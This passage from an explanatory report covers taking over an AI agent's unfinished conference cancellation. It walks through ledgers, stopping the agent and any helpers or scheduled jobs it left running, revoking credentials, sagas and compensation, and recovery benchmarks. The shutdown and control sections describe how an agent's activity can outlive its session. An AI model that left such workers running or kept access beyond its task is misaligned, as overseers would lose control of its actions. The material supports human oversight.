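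| Do not | Refund attendee 90, whom a colleague has already paid |
| Do not | Cancel the venue unless finance's approval still stands |
| Refunds | 74 confirmed, 1 unknown, 45 not made |
| Not checked | The scheduler, and 79 bookings that may have special refund terms |
| First step | Get access to the scheduler and stop the reminder |

The second layer begins with the ledger. The full version has one line per effect, but this one groups similar lines. The ledger covers only actions that went through the agent's payment, email and finance tools, plus one refund found in the provider's records.

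| Effect | Outcome | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| $200 refunds to attendees 1–73 | Confirmed | 73 receipts, matching the provider's records |
| $200 refund to attendee 74 | Unknown | Sent 13:57:10, timed out 13:57:40; no refund visible at 13:58 or 14:20 |
| $200 refund to attendee 90 | Confirmed; made by a colleague at 13:30 | Provider's records |
| Emails to 60 of the people refunded | Sent | Sent messages; bounces not checked |
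| Reply to attendee 12 | Sent; promises a letter | Sent message |
| Request for finance approval | Sent | Finance system |

Next come the obligations. An asterisk marks a deadline that the agent or harness proposed.

| What remains | Owner | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email 14 people refunded but not told | Event manager | 17:00* | Ready |
| Stop the reminder | Event manager | Friday 09:00 | Needs scheduler access |
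| Check 79 bookings for special terms | Event manager | Friday 10:00* | Ready |
| Refund 44 attendees | Event manager | Friday 12:00* | Ready once the terms are clear |
| Settle who receives attendee 88's refund | Event manager | Friday 12:00* | Needs an answer from the attendee |
| Send attendee 12 the promised letter | Event manager | Friday 12:00 | Ready |
| Settle attendee 74's refund | Event manager | Friday 13:57, when the key expires | Unknown; check that nobody else has paid, then resend with key conf-refund-074 |
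| Email the other 46 people | Event manager | Friday 15:00* | Blocked until each refund is confirmed |
| Cancel the venue | Event manager | Friday 17:00 | Ready if approval still stands; phone about the fee first |
| Revoke the agent's payment credential | Payments administrator | Friday 17:00* | Ready once the refunds no longer need it |

The current state has its own table, because these entries will go out of date first:

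| System | Latest reading | Read at | Read again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment provider | 74 refunds; none on payment P-074 | 14:20 | Before resending, and before closing the job |
| Finance | Venue cancellation approved at 14:05 | 14:21 | Just before cancelling |
| Scheduler | Unread; login failed | 14:22 | As soon as the login works |
| Venue booking | Unread; the agent did not submit the form | None | Before phoning the venue |
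| Payment credential | Valid | 14:00 | After the administrator revokes it |

The last records are the agent's reasons and doubts, with whatever supports them:

| Agent's note | Support |
|---|---|
| Left the venue form because it charges the full fee at once; a call might reduce it | Saved copy of the form; the reduction is untested |
| Attendee 88's employer paid for the ticket, so the refund may belong to the employer | Agent's note only |
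| Refunds can't be reversed | Agent's belief, not tested |
| Why 13 people refunded by the agent have no email | Reason not recorded |

Each entry links to the matching point in the trace, the third layer. For attendee 74, the link opens the trace at 13:57:08, when the harness logged that it was about to send the refund. The event manager can then read the request, the timeout and the failed search in order, without going through the 73 earlier refunds.

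## Taking control, then resuming or unwinding

The event manager has read the report but has not yet accepted the job. Before changing anything, they need to know that the agent can't make further changes and that nobody else is working on the same refunds. Then they can decide whether to finish the cancellation or undo it.

### Stopping everything the agent started

A report that the agent is no longer running describes only one process. Any helper agents it started, jobs it queued or messages it left with a scheduler can carry on without it.

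*SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) addresses a similar problem in long database jobs that split into parallel processes. Every split and merge goes through one component, so that component has a record of every process. To cancel a job, it kills all the processes, then aborts any unfinished steps, and finally undoes the finished ones. The order matters for the conference too, because a helper left running could keep making refunds while the event manager tried to reverse them.

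The event manager, or someone technical on their behalf, can check that:

1. The agent's process has ended and nothing will restart it automatically.
2. Every helper agent on the harness's list has ended.
3. Queues and schedulers hold no active jobs that the agent created.
4. No request is still awaiting a reply.
5. The affected systems show no new activity from the agent's accounts for several minutes.

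The last check may reveal a helper that the harness never recorded, but it can't rule out a job scheduled for tomorrow, so the schedulers still need to be checked. In the conference job, the scheduler login failed, so the event manager can take over but has to treat the stop as incomplete.

Withdrawing the agent's credentials protects against anything these checks miss. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes that a helper should have only the permissions that everyone above it in the chain of delegation still holds. If *P*₁ to *Pₖ* are the unexpired permissions at each level, the helper's permissions are

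*P*₁ ∩ *P*₂ ∩ … ∩ *Pₖ*

Under this rule, removing the conference agent's permission to make refunds would also remove it from every helper. If each helper has an independent token, someone has to find and revoke every token. Tallam tested the core of the policy software but not a full system with live agents.

Zhu and colleagues explain that some providers check permission only when they accept a request, so revoking a credential may not stop one that has already been sent.

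The conference report leaves revoking the payment credential until last because the remaining refunds may need it. It would be safer for the payments administrator to give the event manager separate access and revoke the agent's credential immediately. Anyone who still needs to resend a request should first check that the provider will recognise the old idempotency key under the new login.

### Keeping to one writer

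Two parties can interfere with each other even if both check a record before changing it. In *Atomix*, Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) simulated four agents working on the same retail orders, some trying to cancel an order and others trying to change its address. Locking the order only during each read or write hardly helped, because the order could change while an agent was planning what to do with it. There were 4.91 conflicts per run with this lock, compared with 4.97 without any lock. Holding the lock from the first read to the final write prevented the conflicts, though agents had to wait 112 milliseconds on average.

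A person may take several minutes to act on a record after reading it, so a conflict has much more time to arise. The event manager should therefore reserve the whole refund job and ask the colleague who refunded attendee 90 to pass on any further requests.

Software can enforce a change of control by increasing a counter and rejecting actions that carry the old number. TaskVM uses this method to reject actions the agent proposed before a person stepped in, but Yang and colleagues note that it cannot reverse actions already sent. An outside payment provider is unlikely to check the counter, so the harness has to, and anyone who logs in to the provider directly can still bypass that check.

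### Accepting responsibility explicitly

Air traffic controllers change shifts while aircraft are still in their airspace. The US Federal Aviation Administration's air traffic control order, JO 7110.65, sets out four steps for relieving a controller:

1. The incoming controller previews the position, including the traffic and status information.
2. The outgoing controller gives a spoken briefing, and the incoming one asks questions.
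3. The incoming controller indicates that they have assumed responsibility, and the outgoing one releases the position.
4. The incoming controller checks the information, while the outgoing one looks for omissions and watches to see whether help is needed.

Google's book *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) describes a similar exchange for people managing a software failure. The outgoing incident commander says, "You're now the incident commander, okay?" and stays on the call until the other person firmly acknowledges the handoff. Everyone else working on the incident then hears about the change. The book also says only the operations team should modify the system during an incident.

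Both procedures separate receiving information from accepting responsibility. A handoff screen should do the same, because someone may open a report without intending to take over. The event manager's acceptance might read: "I took over the conference cancellation at 14:40. The agent has stopped, but nobody has checked the scheduler. Please send all refund requests to me."

A crashed agent cannot wait for someone to accept the handoff, so the harness has to block further changes until someone does, and alert another person if nobody accepts in time. For the conference, the alert has to go out early enough for that other person to find the scheduler password before 09:00 on Friday.

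### What can be undone

The successor's options depend on which of these classes each effect belongs to:

| Class | What it means | In the conference job |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Someone can restore the earlier state, leaving nothing behind | Pausing the reminder, if someone restarts it before it is due |
| Compensatable | A later action can offset the effect, but the original still happened | Refunding $200 |
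| Irreversible | No later action can restore what was lost | An attendee reads the cancellation email and gives up a non-refundable hotel room |

Systems classify the same action differently. TaskVM treats a mistaken notification as compensatable, because a second message can cancel it, and a completed financial settlement as irreversible. Atomix treats emails as irreversible and refundable purchases as reversible at a cost. Both ways of classifying messages are defensible, because a correction can change what people believe, but they will still have read the first message. The event manager therefore can't learn much from a label alone, so the report should also state how to offset the effect and what would remain afterwards.

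An effect can also move from one class to another. If someone cancels the venue booking by mistake, a phone call may restore it that afternoon, but not after another customer has taken the date.

### How sagas work

Garcia-Molina and Salem gave the name *saga* to a long job made up of smaller transactions that each finish on their own. A database normally treats a transaction as all or nothing and may lock the records involved until it ends, which is impractical for a job lasting hours or days. A saga releases the records after each step, but pairs the step with a compensating one in case the job has to stop.

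If the steps are *T*₁ to *Tₙ* and their compensations are *C*₁, *C*₂ and so on, the system guarantees one of two sequences. Either every step finishes,

*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *Tₙ*

or the job stops after step *j* and the system compensates for the finished steps in reverse order:

*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *Tⱼ*, *Cⱼ*, …, *C*₂, *C*₁

For one attendee, cancelling the conference might look like this:

| Step | Compensation |
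|---|---|
| *T*₁: refund $200 | *C*₁: ask for the $200 back |
| *T*₂: send an email about the cancellation | *C*₂: send a correction |
| *T*₃: cancel the venue | *C*₃: book the venue again |

Undoing the steps in reverse order works well here. The event manager would rebook the venue, then tell people that the conference was back on, and then ask for money.

A compensation undoes the meaning of a step but does not necessarily restore the old data. Garcia-Molina and Salem give the example of cancelling a flight reservation. The system subtracts one from the current number of reservations instead of restoring the number from before the booking, because other people may have booked seats since. Similarly, if the event manager restored Thursday morning's attendee spreadsheet, they could erase a colleague's later note about attendee 90.

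Before anything goes wrong, the system also has to save the information each compensation would need. In Garcia-Molina and Salem's design, a step finishes by recording which compensation would undo it and any details that compensation needs. For each refund, an agent's ledger could likewise store the payment reference and a way to contact the attendee.

Undoing the work is called backward recovery. The alternative is forward recovery, in which the system continues from a save-point, a kind of checkpoint. The two can be combined. If a job had a save-point after step 2, finished step 3 and crashed during step 4, the system could discard the unfinished part of step 4, compensate for step 3 and continue from the save-point. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest pure forward recovery for jobs that can always succeed eventually, such as calculating interest on a list of bank accounts. Refunding a list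 of attendees is a similar job, as long as the conference is still cancelled.

### Where compensation fails

Later work may depend on the step that someone wants to undo. Zhu and colleagues' method restricts compensation for a step while an effect that depends on it exists or is pending. Suppose a conference's venue booking was cancelled, and the caterer therefore agreed to move the lunch order to another event. Rebooking the venue would not restore the lunch order.

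Reverse order handles many dependencies, but the order in which actions happened is only a rough guide to which ones depend on others. Two refunds to different people are independent, so the event manager can deal with them in either order. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) records the dependencies between operations as a graph and uses it to choose which operations to compensate and in what order. The graph can include only the dependencies the system has identified, and the caterer's decision probably wouldn't be among them.

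Other people can also respond to an effect before anyone compensates for it. Attendees may have cancelled trains, accepted other invitations or, like attendee 12, started an insurance claim. Sagas deliberately let others see and use partial results, whereas a database could hide unfinished work by keeping its records locked.

Permission to do something doesn't always include permission to undo it. The organiser's instruction to pay each attendee $200 doesn't authorise anyone to charge their cards $200 later. Even if the original permission covered both, it may have expired by the time the successor needs it.

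The compensation itself can fail. Garcia-Molina and Salem describe a system that is stuck because an error in a compensating step prevents it from completing or abandoning that step. They suggest trying an alternative version of the step or having a person repair it, and call manual repair inelegant but practical. Zhu and colleagues point out that a compensation can also time out, leaving its own outcome unknown. Each compensation therefore needs its own ledger entry, receipt and, where possible, idempotency key.

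### What recovery software can promise

Few systems offer any way of undoing an agent's work, and the survey by Ding and colleagues calls rollback "the rarest capability".

SagaLLM applies sagas to plans carried out by several agents. It records the task's data, each operation with its reasoning and compensation, and the dependencies between operations. Chang and Geng say that a job should end either complete or with a coherent return to its original state, though they acknowledge that they relax the usual database guarantees. A full return is possible only if every effect has a compensation that works, so most jobs that send email can't be fully reversed.

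*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, presented in May 2026) puts the recovery process in ordinary software around an existing agent. RAC logs each tool call before running it. If the call fails, RAC retries it when the error looks temporary, then asks a language model for an alternative tool. If neither works, it undoes everything in reverse order and tells the agent what happened. Developers can specify how to undo each action, or a language model can work it out.

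Perera and colleagues tested this on a group booking in which the third of three flights always failed, so the agent had to cancel the first two. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, RAC succeeded in two of three runs, SagaLLM in one and an ordinary agent in none. With GPT-5.4, no system succeeded in any of its three runs. These samples are tiny, and Perera and colleagues had to repair SagaLLM's code before testing it.

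RAC's design also has two weaknesses that matter for the conference. If RAC can't find a compensation for a tool, it assumes the tool has no side effects. Perera and colleagues chose this so that harmless actions, such as printing text, wouldn't cause errors, but it could lead RAC to treat a sent email as harmless too. The published procedure also stops the rollback at the first compensation that fails and reports the error to the user. The user would then have to take over a half-finished rollback and would need a handoff report for it.

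Atomix avoids some compensation by delaying actions that can't be undone. It holds an email until the related work is ready to become final, and discards it if the work fails before then. In a test with emails that should never have gone out, Mohammadi and colleagues counted how many did:

| Approach | Unwanted emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 |
| Return to a checkpoint and replay | 200 |
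| Atomix with email wrongly labelled | 300 |
| Saga with compensation | 400 |
| No protection | 500 |

These approaches also sent all 500 emails that should have gone out. Two other methods matched Atomix's zero after the researchers set them up specifically for email. The mislabelled version shows how much the result depends on someone classifying each tool correctly.

When Atomix abandons a job, it marks each effect as clean, leaked or unresolved. "Clean" means compensation worked, "leaked" means something irreversible had already gone out, and "unresolved" covers cases such as a failed or missing compensation. These labels would be useful in a handoff report, along with any emails still waiting for release. But Atomix can't make several irreversible actions happen together. If it releases one email and the next repeatedly fails, it can only record which one went out.

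### Recovery depends on when the fault struck

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measures an agent's ability to do a task separately from its ability to recover from a fault. It runs each task twice, once normally and once with a fault. In the main experiment, the fault was a lost reply: the service made the requested change, but the agent never received the response. Two small open-weight models completed 83.5% of tasks without the fault. When they could do a task normally, they recovered from the fault in only 46.7% of cases. Simply retrying produced duplicate effects in 53.3% of all trials.

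A further experiment used Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 on four tasks and varied the timing of the fault. The figures are recovery rates among runs in which the model could do the task normally:

| Recovery method | Before any change | Partway through | After the change, with the reply lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry | 77.2% | 0% | 43.1% |
| Add idempotency keys | 77.4% | 0% | 46.0% |
| Check, then retry if needed | 76.9% | 25.9% | 75.0% |

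A fault partway through was the hardest to recover from. Checking first rescued only one of the four tasks, a cloud deployment where the agent saw that the new service already existed and went on to the next step. In a task using the version-control system Git, an abandoned lock file blocked further work, and the method had no permitted way to remove it. A successor may therefore need a repair tool or extra access as well as an accurate account of the damage.

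Adding keys helped little because most of the services did not use them to block duplicates. When Sah and colleagues made every service in the full set of twelve tasks use them this way, recovery from lost replies reached 97.2%, with no duplicates. They left sagas and checkpoints out of the comparison and did not test faults during compensation, so these results provide little evidence about how well agents can unwind a job.

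### What a checkpoint leaves untouched

Many coding tools have a rewind button, but it may not undo everything the agent did. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's checkpoints track changes made with the agent's file-editing tools, and users can restore the files, the conversation or both. The checkpoints don't track changes made by shell commands, such as deleting or moving a file. They also generally miss edits that a person makes outside Claude Code or that another session makes at the same time.

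If the conference agent were built this way, rewinding could restore its attendee list and remove the record of its refunds from the conversation, so the agent might issue them again. Similarly, in the Atomix test, replaying from a checkpoint sent emails that should not have gone out.

A rollback can restore more when one platform controls all the data involved, as with the Replit database that Jason Lemkin recovered. Before any rollback, a successor should check exactly what it restores and whether it would overwrite other people's newer work.

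### Deciding whether to finish or undo the work

Once in control, the successor can work through the decision in this order:

1. *Resolve unknown outcomes.* Look for receipts, or wait if an earlier request could still take effect. If an outcome stays unknown, take only actions that are safe in every case.
2. *Deal with imminent deadlines.* Take the step that is easiest to undo, such as pausing a message or asking for an extension. If a deadline will arrive before the unknowns can be resolved, do this first.
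3. *Compare finishing with undoing.* Confirm what the person who requested the work wants now, then compare the costs.
4. *Act and record.* Log each action before taking it, save the receipt, and stop to reconsider if something unexpected happens.

For the comparison, let *F* be the cost of finishing, including any harm it would cause. Let *K* be the cost of compensating and *H* the harm that would remain afterwards. Finishing is better when

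*F* < *K* + *H*

Money already spent matters only if one of the choices would recover it. *H* is easy to underestimate because it includes things that don't appear in any log, such as attendees' cancelled hotel rooms and their trust in the organiser.

The successor can treat each effect differently, for example by keeping the refunds, correcting the emails and leaving the venue alone. They can also wait if the organiser is undecided and no deadline is close. It makes sense to pause refunds in the meantime, because each extra one would make the cancellation harder to undo.

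### The conference, if it stays cancelled

At 14:40, a fresh lookup shows that attendee 74's refund went through under the key conf-refund-074. The key identifies it as the agent's request, so nobody needs to send it again. The agent has now made 74 refunds and sent 60 emails about them.

The agent's records show 46 refunds still to make, but a colleague has already paid one of them, attendee 90's. The event manager therefore needs to make 45 refunds, worth $9,000 in total. Emails still need to go to 60 people, of whom 15 have their refunds and 45 don't.

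The reminder is the nearest fixed deadline, so the event manager asks an administrator for access to the scheduler, stops the reminder and saves the confirmation. Meanwhile, they can email the 15 people who already have their refunds.

The event manager should finish the refunds, because undoing them would mean asking people to return money that the organiser would still owe them. The manager checks the 79 unread bookings for special terms, asks attendee 88 who should receive the refund, and then pays the remaining attendees, emailing each one once their refund has a receipt. Attendee 12 gets the promised letter by noon on Friday.

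The event manager phones the venue before Friday's 17:00 deadline to ask about a lower fee, then checks that finance's approval still stands and cancels. The cancellation is best left until late in the job, provided the deadline is safe, because changing course would be much harder without the venue.

### The conference, if it is reinstated

Suppose that at 15:00, before the event manager has sent any more emails or refunds, the organiser decides to hold the conference after all. Undoing the agent's work means sending 74 requests for repayment and 60 corrections. Attendee 90 also needs a repayment request, which makes 75, but a rollback based only on the agent's ledger would miss it because a colleague made that refund.

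The alternative is to finish refunding everyone and then invite all 120 people to book again. Suppose one in five people who receive a refund decides not to return:

| | Undo the cancellation | Finish it, then reopen bookings |
|---|---|---|
| Further refunds | 0 | 45 |
| People asked to pay again | 75 | 120 |
| People who don't return | 15 | 24 |
| Refunded ticket money not recovered | $3,000 | $4,800 |

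Undoing the work costs less and disturbs fewer people. The one-in-five figure is invented, but if the rate is the same for both groups, undoing the cancellation always loses less because fewer people have to decide whether to pay again.

The event manager first phones the venue to confirm the booking. The agent never submitted the cancellation form, but nobody has checked the booking since. The event manager also asks finance to withdraw its approval, in case somebody else sees it and cancels the venue. The reminder can go out on Friday if its wording is still correct, but the event manager needs access to the scheduler to check it.

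Next, they ask the payment provider whether it can still cancel any of the refunds. The agent believed refunds couldn't be reversed but never tested this. If the provider can't cancel a refund, the event manager has to ask that attendee to pay again.

The 60 people who received a cancellation email can get the correction and the payment request in one message. The 15 who got a refund but no email need a different explanation, because they may not know that anyone cancelled the conference. The 45 people who got neither don't need a correction. Attendee 12 needs a separate reply, since a letter confirming the cancellation would now be false and the insurance claim may have to change.

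Each repayment gets its own line in the ledger, linked to the original refund, which stays on record. If an attendee decides not to come back, the event manager records that decision, releases their place and closes the request for payment.
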